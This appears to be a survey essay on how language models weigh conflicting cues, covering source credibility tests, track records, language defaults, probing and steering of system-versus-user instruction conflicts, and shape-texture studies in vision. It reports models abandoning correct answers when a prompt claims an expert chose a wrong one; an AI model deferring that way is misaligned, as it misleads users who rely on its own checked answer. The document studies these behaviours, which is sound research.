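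In the test with two documents, the language of the question was a separate cue. The published labels are not entirely consistent, but on the most natural reading, all six models did better when the question was in the language of the true document. For names GPT-4o-mini knew in both languages, it answered correctly 66.0% of the time when the question was in the true document's language and 29.1% when it was in the false document's language.

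### One supplied source against another

A test of how models choose between sources has to prevent the model's own knowledge from influencing the choice. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did this by using 7,440 pairs of contradictory claims about fictional people, places and things. They attributed the claims to invented sources, such as a government registry or a social media user with a random name. They presented the claims in both orders and measured how far the source labels shifted the probability of each answer.

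Of the 13 open-weight models, 11 favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The models also gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and to accounts with more followers. A named person's age or gender mattered little. However, Schuster and colleagues could reverse a preference by repeating the less credible source's claim.

Most models seldom used the option to say that the question couldn't be answered, although the prompt gave them little basis for an answer. Even with this option, 11 models ranked the four source types as before.

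Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models named the source they also favoured in their behaviour, and the stated preference was significantly stronger. In 38, they named the other source. A model's stated view of a source therefore only imperfectly predicts how much weight it gives that source's claims.

### Identifying a cue and using it

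*What Counts as Evidence?* examines that gap in more detail. Zhang and colleagues gave 13 models 500 scenarios in which reports conflict. They tested separately whether a model could identify a cue and whether the cue affected its choice. Each request started a new conversation, so a model never saw its earlier answers.

One test swaps two observers' track records, as in the earlier example of Ana and Ben's conflicting messages about a meeting. One observer, who has been right seven times out of eight, reports that a binder is in the upper cabinet. The other, who has been right four times out of eight, reports that it is in the lower one. The model can answer "equal" or "not enough information" when asked which observer has the better record, but it must pick one of the two cabinets when asked to choose between them.

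A simple calculation shows how much the records could matter. Assume that the cabinets are equally likely at the start, that the observers err independently, and that past accuracy is a fair guide to present accuracy. If *p*₁ is the accuracy of the observer who reports the upper cabinet and *p*₂ that of the other observer, then:

odds of upper to lower = [*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)] × [(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *p*₂]

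With accuracies of 7/8 and 4/8, the odds are 7 to 1 for the upper cabinet. Swapping the accuracy records makes the odds 7 to 1 for the lower cabinet. A model that considered only the two reports and their accuracy records would change its answer after every swap. But the scenarios also include a trusted record of where the binder was earlier in the day, which could reasonably lead a model to favour one cabinet. This is one reason not to treat an unchanged answer as an error.

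The next table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios. The first column of figures shows how often the model identified the better observer. The others show how far its choices shifted, in percentage points, when one cue changed.

| Model | Identified the better source | Track records exchanged | Reports from separate evidence | Later event | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
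| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol were almost equally good at identifying the better observer. Swapping the records did not change Qwen's choices but reversed GPT-6 Sol's every time. The same was true in the 80 scenarios that Zhang and colleagues rewrote in more natural prose.

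Occasional failures to identify the better record can't explain why Qwen3.8-27B showed no effect. The effect was still zero when Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the scenarios in which a model had identified the better observer both before and after the exchange. But the identification score overstates how well some models read the records. When the two observers had equally good records, Qwen3.8-27B identified them as equal at most 3% of the time and usually gave another answer. GPT-6 Sol identified them as equal 99% of the time.

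The direct question also draws attention to the records, while the question about the cabinet doesn't mention them. A model may compare the records only when asked to. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 could find contradictions in a request when asked, but hardly ever mentioned them while carrying out the request. A gap between what a model can identify when asked and what affects its choice therefore doesn't show that the model noticed the better record and set it aside. Changes to the prompt can narrow this gap in some models.

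### Independent evidence, event time and text order

Two reports are stronger evidence than one only if they come from different observations. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding to a single report in stages. First the same messenger repeated the report, then a second messenger passed on the same original record, and finally the second messenger passed on a separate record instead. The figures show the change in support for the reported claim at each stage, in percentage points.

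| Model | Same messenger repeats the report | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B behaved almost as they should, giving repetition little weight and responding strongly to new evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 moved 17.3 points towards a claim just because the messenger repeated it, a milder form of the weakness that Schuster and colleagues found in open-weight models. GPT-6 Sol moved away from a repeated claim, but the study doesn't establish why.

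A separate record shifted GPT-6 Sol's response by 42.3 points here, compared with 0.7 in the main comparison, which also varied track records and the quality of the evidence. A model's sensitivity to one cue can thus depend heavily on the other cues in the prompt, so a single figure for "use of independent evidence" could mislead.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of time by giving models a report that conflicted with a trusted record from 10:00. The report described the situation at either 08:00, which made it out of date, or noon. All seven models in the main table supported the report more often when it described noon, including the Qwen models that ignored track records.

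The researchers separately varied whether the report came before or after the trusted record in the text. This order should make no difference when every event has a time attached. A negative figure in the main table means that the model favoured whatever came later, as Qwen3.5-27B did strongly. InternVL3.5-14B, a smaller open-weight model, favoured whatever came earlier, by 39.4 points. GPT-5.4's average effect was −13.8 points, but order mattered much more when the report was current (−26.0) than when it was out of date (−1.7).

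Most of these differences disappeared when Zhang and colleagues added evidence that settled the question, a trusted record of where the binder was at the time. With that record, 11 of the 13 models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. The other two, the smallest Qwen models, often failed to answer in the required format. A test containing only questions with settled answers would not have separated Qwen3.8-27B from GPT-6 Sol.

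### Text against numbers

Sources can also differ in form, as when a nurse writes that a patient is stable while the readings show a decline. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) generated artificial series of risk scores between 0 and 1 and written summaries without risk figures. They paired each series with a summary that pointed the other way and asked seven small models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, whether the next score would be above or below 0.5.

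The models predicted well from either source alone, so the conflict items mostly measured which source they relied on more. All four Qwen3 models relied more on the numbers. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B leaned towards the text, perhaps partly because they were slightly worse at reading the numbers. Gemma 2 9B was the most balanced. Nearly all the models gave more weight to whichever source came last.

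Carletti and colleagues then added a reason to prefer one source. In one example, a patient's scores rise from 0.74 to 0.96 between 14:02 and 14:09, while a summary covering 14:26 to 14:33 describes the risk as low. The question is about 14:34, so the summary is the better source. Models followed the more recent source fairly consistently, which agrees with the large effects of event time in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios.

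The models were worse at preferring the more reliable source than at preferring the more recent one, but the test may partly explain this. To make the numbers unreliable, Carletti and colleagues deleted half of them at random. In one of their examples, the remaining scores are 0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16, and the summary describes the risk as high. The benchmark counts "high" as correct, but a careful reader could reasonably trust the four scores. A stronger sign of unreliability, such as a faulty sensor, would make the comparison with recency fairer.

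The models did worst when the second source was a forecast from an external tool. The forecast was always wrong, but the prompt said that the tool had analysed the same observations. When the forecast came after the observations, Qwen3 and Gemma often scored close to zero, while Llama and Mistral were much less affected. The observations clearly contradicted the forecast, so a model that weighed both sources should have questioned it at least some of the time, although trusting a specialised tool can be reasonable and the prompt did not give the tool's past accuracy.

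### The model's answer against a named authority

In some prompts, the only challenge to the model's answer is a statement that someone else chose differently. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested the effect of such statements using 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Four models answered every question under 11 conditions, giving 220,000 responses.

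One condition had no added sentence, and another added a filler sentence saying the question came from an evaluation set. Seven conditions named the same wrong option but attributed it to different sources, namely a subject expert, most people, another AI assistant, a student, or a source that is correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. In the last two, the expert or the majority chose the right option.

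A simple count of how often models choose the named wrong option would include questions they would have got wrong anyway. Ravikiran and Vohra therefore count only the questions that the model answered correctly without the added sentence:

Adoption rate = switches to the named wrong option ÷ valid responses to questions first answered correctly

Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly without the added sentence. With the sentence, it chooses the named option on 300 questions, including 100 of the 500 it had answered correctly. If all its responses are valid, the simple rate is 30% (300 of 1,000) and the adoption rate is 20% (100 of 500). For GPT-5.4, the simple rate was 21.4% and the adoption rate was 10.1%, averaged over the expert, majority, AI and student conditions.

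| Model | AI assistant | Student | Majority | Expert | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 17.0% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 5.4% | 12.9% | 37.0% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 34.7% | 20.4% | 37.0% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 66.0% | 1.3% | 58.6% |

The expert was the most persuasive of the four sources for every model, with an overall adoption rate of 41.1%, compared with 12.5% for the majority. Titles have a less consistent effect on whether models follow instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed an intern more often than a chief executive. Gemma responded strongly to a source's stated accuracy, while Qwen followed sources about equally often whether they were usually right or usually wrong.

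Some of the switches are hard to defend. One question asked for "Leo is taller than Cathy" in logical notation, where *Txy* means that *x* is taller than *y*. GPT-5.4 correctly chose *Tlc* on its own, and kept that answer when another AI had supposedly chosen *Tcl*. It switched when an expert had supposedly chosen *Tcl*, although the question contained everything needed to check the answer.

Deferring to experts could still be a good policy overall. With the filler sentence, the models averaged 49.9% accuracy. This fell to 30.0% when the expert was wrong and rose to 84.9% when the expert was right. If experts are right with probability *p*, the average accuracy with an expert's answer in the prompt is:

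84.9*p* + 30.0(1 − *p*)

This exceeds 49.9% once *p* is above about 0.36, so the models would gain from an expert who was right only four times out of ten. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the wrong options here were chosen at random, and a real expert's mistakes would be more tempting. Still, a high adoption rate is not enough to call a model gullible, because that depends on how often such claims are true, which the prompt didn't reveal.

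As in ClashEval, models kept their answers more often when the question was easier. The adoption rate was 6.6% on English questions that the other three models all got right and 27.8% on those that all three got wrong, though the second group had few cases.

Comparisons between languages are less informative because the questions in the five languages were not translations of one another. Claude's adoption rate was 3.8% in English and 24.0% in Tamil, but the Indian-language questions were harder for the models even without a misleading claim. GPT-5.4 had a lower rate in Hindi than in English.

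Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often a model switches to the same wrong option after the filler sentence. Small figures, such as Claude's 1.3% for the AI assistant, may therefore only be ordinary variation between responses. The English wording also differs slightly between sources, since the student "guessed" an option while the others "chose" one. Neither problem is likely to explain the large gap between the expert and the majority, but both make the ranking of the weaker sources uncertain.

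## Where defaults come from and what changes them

Researchers can test which part of training produces a default by running the same conflict items on versions of a model from different training stages. Oh and colleagues did this with OLA, using three 32-billion-parameter versions from each of two model families, Qwen and OLMo. The first version, the base model, has had only pretraining. The second has also had *preference tuning*, which trains a model to favour the kinds of responses that people or other models judged better. The third has had reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

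Preference tuning moved both families towards Korean. The tuned models passed more of the prompts that called for Korean than the base models did, and fewer of those that called for English. The versions trained with reinforcement learning partly reversed this shift. Oh and colleagues suggest that rewarding only correct answers may favour English, because a model is more reliable in English, but they did not test this. The evidence is clearer for OLMo, because its third version is the second with further training. The third Qwen model, QwQ, had a different kind of post-training from the second, so more than one thing changed.

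Post-training also made the models more likely to insert characters from an unrelated script, which the base models rarely did. On prompts with Korean grammar, these characters appeared in 0.2% of the OLMo base model's responses, 1.9% after training on example conversations, 7.8% after preference tuning and about 10% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning moved the choice of language back towards English but did not remove the stray characters.

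Post-training can also push a model towards English, as it did with Llama 3 70B on Marchisio and colleagues' Korean prompts. The direction presumably depends on the examples and rewards each developer used. Kim and colleagues studied users switching language mid-conversation. They guess that some models stay in the earlier language because developers trained them to be consistent and not to give in to users too easily, but this is also untested.

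### Where a language takes hold inside a model

Comparing stages of training can show that a default has changed, but not how the model produces it. To study how, researchers examine the model's internal activity. A language model passes each token of the prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the token's *state*, a long list of numbers. The last token's state matters most here because the model uses it to generate the first token of its answer.

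*Activation patching* tests what a state contributes by moving it from one run of the model to another:

1. Run the model on a prompt that it handles well, and save the last token's state at one layer.
2. Run the model on a prompt that it handles badly, and replace the last token's state at the same layer with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish its answer, and see what has changed.
4. Repeat the procedure at other layers.

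Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, applied this to translation in Gemma 3 4B, a base model with 34 layers. They paired a translation the model did badly, such as Kashmiri into Chinese, with a translation of the same content that it did well, such as Hindi into English. As a control, they also used saved states from translations of unrelated sentences. These states can carry the target language but not the content of the sentence being tested.

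| Layer | What the replaced state begins to change | Saved state from the same item | Saved state from a different item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 16 | The answer switches to English | Match with the English reference rises from 8.0 to 28.5 | Rises from 7.8 to 28.5 |
| 17 | The answer gains the right content | Accuracy on a reading test rises from 22% to 71% | Stays at about 26% |
| About 24 | The answer switches to a particular language other than English | 44% of Khmer answers become Chinese, but 12% of Norwegian ones become Swedish | Not the main comparison here |

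At layer 16, a state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the state must have carried the language rather than the content. At layer 17, only the state from the same item helped. The reading test has four options, so 26% is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The three changes occurred in the same order in two larger base models, each with 32 layers. They began at layers 18, 19 and 28 in Qwen3.5-9B and at layers 13, 14 and 24 in Llama 3.1 8B, where the switch to English was more gradual.

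Qian and Scherrer describe the first stage as an English default. This experiment is better evidence for the order of the stages than for that description, because the saved states that switched answers to English came from prompts that asked for English. The switches show that a request for English takes effect early, but they don't show that English appears without a request. Every translation prompt also named its target language, so the results may not explain how an assistant chooses a language when the user hasn't specified one.

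*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) provides more direct evidence of English in the middle layers. The evidence comes from Llama 3 8B, which often answers in English when the prompt is in another language. The method converts the state at each layer into the tokens that the model would predict if it stopped there. With prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese, the predictions were mostly English in the early and middle layers, even when the final answer was in the right language. In those cases, the right language replaced English as the main language of the predictions in the last few layers, whereas English remained the main language when the final answer was in the wrong one.

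Nie and colleagues raised the share of responses entirely in the right language from 36.5% to 68.9% by replacing a single token. They replaced the first token in the wrong language with the one chosen by a version of the model trained on multilingual conversations. This fits the pattern in OLA, where answers that opened in the wrong language almost never switched to the right one.

Nie and colleagues then looked for neurons, the units within each layer, that contributed to the wrong token. They switched off the 100 neurons whose influence had fallen most in the multilingual version. This raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8%, averaged over 14 languages. Switching off the 100 neurons that were most often influential made no difference, so the result depended on which neurons they chose. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by less than 2 points.

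The claim that this matches multilingual training for most languages is generous. The multilingual version got about 98% of lines right, while the edited model got only 40.3% right in Korean. Still, changing the model's internal activity changed its behaviour, so these neurons affect that behaviour as well as predicting failures.

### Reading and steering a choice between instructions

Researchers have used similar methods on conflicts between system and user messages. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes a state as its input. It multiplies each number *h* in the state by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

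score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Here *b* is a constant. A positive score predicts that the response will follow the system message, and a negative score predicts that it will follow the user. Training sets the probe's weights but doesn't change the language model.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system message in only 10% of their conflicts. The best probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, using the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two outcomes, so guessing gives 0.5. A second classifier received only the type of conflict, the wording of each side, and which instruction was in which message. It reached 0.80, so the internal state seems to contain information beyond these surface features.

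The 17-point gap may be an overestimate, however. The surface classifier adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so it can't represent a tendency to write prose rather than JSON, which favours the system message in one direction of the swap and the user in the other. A classifier that could combine features might score higher than 0.80.

It is also unclear whether the probes detect a general sign of whose instruction the model will follow. Probes worked well on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b too, with best scores of 0.95 and 0.93. But when Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe on one category of conflict and tested it on the others, the average score was 0.50 in Qwen and 0.56 in gpt-oss. Some of what the probes detect may be specific to the kind of answer the model is about to write.

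*Steering* tests whether a direction in the state affects the response. While the model is writing, the researcher changes its state at one layer:

new state = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is now the whole state, *v* is the direction to push it in and *α* is the strength of the push. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained one probe on each of four conflicts and averaged the four sets of weights to get *v*. Adding *v* at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of responses that followed the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. These figures exclude broken responses, such as endless repetition.

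Compliance rose above 65% in six of the eight combinations (four conflicts, each in two directions) and stayed very low in the other two. Steering worked in both directions for numbered against bulleted lists, as it should if the vector affects whose instruction the model follows. For JSON against plain English, it worked only when the system message asked for plain English, so in that case it may simply have pushed the model towards plain English.

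Some of the successes were also poor answers. In one, the system message required the response to start with "Hello", and the user asked for an explanation of photosynthesis. The steered model began with "Hello", then wrote that it couldn't engage in conversation, and gave a much shorter explanation than it had before steering.

### Why a readable signal need not be the cause

A probe can use anything in the state that varies with the outcome, including by-products that the later layers ignore. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that changing the signal would change the response. In the steering experiment, the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. The average of the four probes separated the outcomes less well but steered the model far better.

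Qian and Scherrer found a similar mismatch for languages. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a state down into a small number of separate features. Fifty features captured more than 90% of the difference between states for Norwegian and states for Swedish, so the distinction was easy to read. But changing those features did not switch the language, and replacing the whole state switched it only 6% to 7% of the time. In the test of switching to English, replacing the whole state worked for 76% to 97% of answers, but changing the selected features had almost no effect.

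A failed intervention doesn't rule out a cause. Qian and Scherrer changed one token's state at one layer at a time, and the model may carry the same information in other tokens or across several layers.

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found that the choice of vector also matters in the same Llama model. Zeng's probes could predict from fairly early layers which instruction the model would follow, with accuracy levelling off around layer 10. The probe weights for system-user conflicts were almost unrelated to those for other conflicts, such as between a majority and a minority. Llama follows majorities much more readily than system messages, so Zeng tried to transfer that obedience by steering with the average state in majority-minority conflicts minus the average state in system-user conflicts.

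Zeng tested the vector by asking for the capital of China, with one message requiring fewer than five words and the other more than 30. Stronger steering made the answer shorter whether the short limit came from the system message or the user. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of who gave the instruction. Because the test used only one question and one type of conflict, a simpler explanation is that the vector shortens answers. Only Balp-Straffon and colleagues' vector reliably favoured the system message, which may be because they built it from the difference between outcomes, whereas Zeng's came from the difference between two kinds of prompt.

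### Stating a rule or asking for reasoning

Developers usually try to change a default by writing a rule into the prompt. Oh and colleagues added a system message that told the model to answer mixed sentences in the matrix language, the one that supplies the grammar. In another version, they also included four worked examples. The table shows how often each model answered in English when the matrix language was English and some phrases were Korean.

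| Model | No rule | Rule | Rule and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 45.7% | 48.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% |

The rule almost eliminated Gemini's errors but made the three open-weight models worse. Qwen 2.5 had the best default of the five models but the lowest score with the rule. It can write English when a prompt names English as the response language, so it must have trouble applying the rule. To apply it, the model has to work out which language supplies the grammar and then act on the result.

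For Korean requests about English texts, the rule told models to distinguish the language of the instruction from the language of the content. Most scores changed by less than 5 points, but OLMo's fell from 77.8% to 55.1%. EXAONE's rose from 67.5% to 71.9%, and to 77.3% with the examples. A developer would therefore need to test a language rule on the specific model and kind of request.

Asking the model to reason about the language first was no more reliable. When Oh and colleagues told each model to choose a response language before answering, most did substantially worse on mixed-language sentences. When the request and the text were in different languages, most did better on prompts that called for an English response and worse on those that called for a Korean one.

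On average, more than 92% of answers were in the language the model had chosen in its reasoning, so most failures came from choosing the wrong language, not from failing to act on the choice. The exception was one model that answered in its chosen language for only 58.7% of prompts with Korean grammar.

Camassa and Shiller found that reasoning helped the models they tested follow a user's stated rule after a run of contrary replies. Because the rule was in the prompt, a model could recover it by rereading. In OLA, the user's expectation is unstated, and more reasoning doesn't help a model that has learned the wrong one.

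### Training on the conflict itself

Oh and colleagues also tried to correct the default with further training. They built 1,079 pairs of responses to mixed Korean and English sentences. In each pair, the preferred response was in the matrix language and the rejected one was not. They then trained OLMo 3.1 with *direct preference optimisation*, a method that makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In the version they used, the quantity to minimise for each pair is:

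loss = −log *σ*(*β* × [log *p*(preferred) − log *p*(rejected)])

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to a response, *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), and *β* is a constant set to 0.1. The loss is 0.69 when the two responses are equally likely, and it approaches zero as the preferred response becomes much more likely than the other. Where possible, both responses came from the model, so that training compared responses it might actually give.

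| Prompts | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|
| English grammar, Korean phrases | 57.4% | 66.3% |
| Korean grammar, English phrases | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| English grammar, Chinese phrases | 32.5% | 49.1% |
| Chinese grammar, English phrases | 97.4% | 95.9% |
| Korean request, English text | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| English request, Korean text | 47.9% | 43.8% |

These figures come from Oh and colleagues' results table. In their text, they instead report a rise from 54.3% to 62.1% for the first row and a final rate of 48.0% for the third, and they don't explain the difference.

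The model improved most on Chinese phrases, although the training pairs contained no Chinese, so it had evidently learned something more general than how to treat Korean words. But it did worse on English requests about Korean texts, and slightly worse on sentences with Chinese grammar. The training pairs contained only mixed sentences, so they gave no examples of when a user wants an answer in the language of a separate text.

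The size of these effects is uncertain. The gain in the first row is about 23 of 258 prompts, and the loss in the last row is about 22 of 540. Oh and colleagues conclude that the original failures came from insufficient training in this skill rather than a fundamental limit. The results partly support this conclusion. Training on about a thousand pairs shifted the default, but the trained model still failed on a third of the English sentences with Korean phrases.

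A more targeted method is to train only on the tokens where an answer goes wrong. *TLPO* (2026) finds positions where the model is prone to slip into another language, tries alternative tokens there and adjusts the model accordingly. It reports better language consistency than competing methods, with no loss of accuracy on other tasks.

### Making evidence count

Prompts can also change how models weigh conflicting reports. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang and colleagues found that some Qwen models could identify the source with the better track record but hardly used this when choosing between two reports. They therefore tried adding four kinds of text to the prompts, none of which contained new evidence: irrelevant text of similar length, a prose restatement of the relevant facts, a ledger of the same facts organised by source, and the ledger plus a general principle for weighing evidence.

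The table shows results for two models with 27 billion parameters. The first two columns of figures give the effect of swapping the sources' track records, and the last two give the size of the effect of changing the text's order. All figures are in percentage points.

| Prompt | Track records, Qwen3.5 | Track records, Qwen3.6 | Text order, Qwen3.5 | Text order, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 4.6 | 41.8 | 26.7 |
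| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Facts restated | 25.6 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Ledger and principle | 64.4 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Restating the facts made both models more sensitive to track records, while irrelevant text did not. Turning the facts into a ledger added little, but stating the principle had a large effect. Once a prompt states how to weigh evidence, a model that ignores track records is failing to follow an instruction, so the last row measures how well the models apply a principle more than what they do by default.

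The restated facts also came after the original scenario, close to the question, so their position may have mattered as well as the repetition. The experiment doesn't separate the two. The effect of text order, by contrast, fell by more than half in both models when only irrelevant text was added.

The additions did not strengthen every cue. In Qwen3.5-27B, the principle reduced the effect of when an event happened by 11.8 points compared with the ledger alone. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B barely responded to track records in any version, but the principle raised its response to a second, independent piece of evidence from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

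## What conflict scores say about robustness

A model that does well on conflict items may seem robust, but "robust" can mean three different things. *Task robustness* means that the model keeps doing its task despite a conflicting, irrelevant cue. A *stable default* means that the model resolves the same conflict the same way across wordings, positions and languages. *Predictive value*, a property of the test, means that the test's results show how the model will behave in ordinary use.

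To show task robustness, a tester needs a correct answer and a good reason to call the cue irrelevant. In the scenarios of Zhang and colleagues, for example, changing the order of two dated reports had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choices, and swapping the sources' track records had none. The small order effect is good, because the order of dated reports carries no information. But a model that never responds to track records is ignoring useful evidence.

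A claim about a stable default needs evidence from many versions of each item, even though the items don't need a correct answer. The spread of results across versions matters as much as the average. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested several ways of signalling the same demographic group to a model, including four for race. Different signals for the same group produced different average outcomes, so a tester who used only one signal could have mistaken its effect for an effect of the group. A stable default is also not always desirable. For example, a model that answered every mixed prompt in Korean would have a perfectly stable default but would fail about half of OLA.

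Showing that a conflict score predicts behaviour elsewhere requires evidence from outside the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats benchmarks as measuring instruments and argues that any inference from a score depends on stated conditions that connect the score to the conclusion. The usual inference is from a benchmark to new data drawn at random. Conflict items don't fit it well, because testers build them to separate cues that often agree in practice. A direct check would compare several models' benchmark scores with how they handle conflicts in real conversations. OLA comes fairly close, since its request templates come from real conversations, but it doesn't include this comparison. Moon and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions about deployment from their own benchmark, which consists mostly of single-turn conflicts between two instructions.

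### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

The most serious challenge to predictive value comes from image recognition. Geirhos and colleagues found that standard networks usually followed texture over shape, and many researchers took this to mean that the networks depend on texture. Burgert and colleagues argue that the conflict images can't support that conclusion, partly because of three faults in the experiment:

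- The texture cue also carried colour and pieces of the original object's outline.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more of the picture than the shape had.
- The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

The first two faults bias the networks' results towards texture, and the third biases the human results towards shape, so together they could exaggerate the difference between people and networks.

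Burgert and colleagues therefore removed cues from ordinary photographs instead of setting them against each other. They took 800 images in 16 categories and altered each in four ways. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape, meaning the form of the object's parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges reduced texture, and converting the image to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people saw the images for a fifth of a second each and chose from a list of category names without icons. The score was the share of accuracy that remained:

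retained accuracy = accuracy on altered images ÷ accuracy on original images

A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 83% with disrupted overall shape, but only 28% with disrupted local shape, where people kept 76%. On these figures, the network depended mainly on local shape, and a prediction based on its texture preference would have greatly overestimated the loss from reduced texture. A ResNet-50 trained with more modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy with disrupted local shape, so the dependence came largely from training.

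The comparison between 80% and 28% is fair only if the two alterations did similar damage. In Burgert and colleagues' own checks, on scales where an untouched image scores 1, the smoothing filter left a texture score of 0.52, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left a shape score of 0.18. The scales measure different properties, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the shuffle may have done more damage than the filter.

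Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They describe every image with the same set of measurements, such as how strongly its brightness varies at different scales. They then find the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories in the clean images. Separability, *J*, is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and the damage from an alteration is:

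Semantic Degradation Index = 1 − *J*(altered) ÷ *J*(clean)

An index of 0 means the categories are as separable as before, and 0.5 means they have lost half of that separability. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths, and compared the effects of blurring and warping at similar index values. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape. Burgert and colleagues found the opposite order.

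The result depends on how strong the blurring and warping are. When Jiang and colleagues matched the two for damage, the network EfficientNet kept more of its accuracy under warping than under blurring. At one pair of unmatched settings, it kept 75.5% under blurring and 72.7% under warping.

However, the new study doesn't settle the question, because it also changed the alterations. Blurring removes fine outlines as well as texture, and it left a score of only 0.57 on one of the two shape measures. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture could therefore come from local shape, the cue that mattered most in the earlier study. The index also depends on a fixed set of measurements, which may not reflect the information a network uses. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, models and images they tested.

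### When a conflict score is the right evidence

Jiang and colleagues also give the best reply to the challenge, which is that conflict tests measure preference while suppression tests measure reliance. A network can follow texture when cues conflict and still recognise most objects without it. The suppression results therefore refute the inference from preference to reliance, but they don't by themselves refute the finding about preference. The faults in the conflict images remain.

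Which test is more useful depends on how often the cues disagree in practice. Let *c* be the share of ordinary inputs that contain a conflict:

failure rate in use = *c* × failure rate with a conflict + (1 − *c*) × failure rate without one

Suppose one model fails on 40% of inputs with a conflict and 2% of the rest, while another fails on 10% and 4%. If conflicts make up 5% of inputs, the first model fails less often overall (3.9% against 4.3%). If they make up 10%, the second fails less often (4.6% against 5.8%). So a conflict score can't rank models for ordinary use without an estimate of how often conflicts occur. Some rare conflicts, such as those that involve a safety rule, may also matter more than common ones.

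Cues probably conflict more often in text than in photographs. People ask questions in Korean about English texts, and users contradict system messages, but no photograph shows a cat with an elephant's skin. When a conflict test closely resembles such prompts, a developer needs to know the model's preference. Reliance matters more for cues that normally agree, such as the star rating and the wording of a product review.

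### A suppression test for text

Product reviews could provide a text version of the suppression test. The task would be to decide whether each buyer was satisfied, with the correct answers coming from a separate survey of the buyers. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Collect ordinary reviews, without selecting for cases where the stars and the text disagree.
2. Make one version without stars, one in which neutral phrases of similar length replace the opinions, and one with both changes.
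3. Give each version to people or to a simple classifier, and adjust the changes until removing the stars and weakening the text cost these judges about the same accuracy.
4. Run the model on every version, along with a control in which neutral phrases replace parts of the text that express no opinion.
5. Reverse the stars in a separate set of reviews, to measure preference on the same material.

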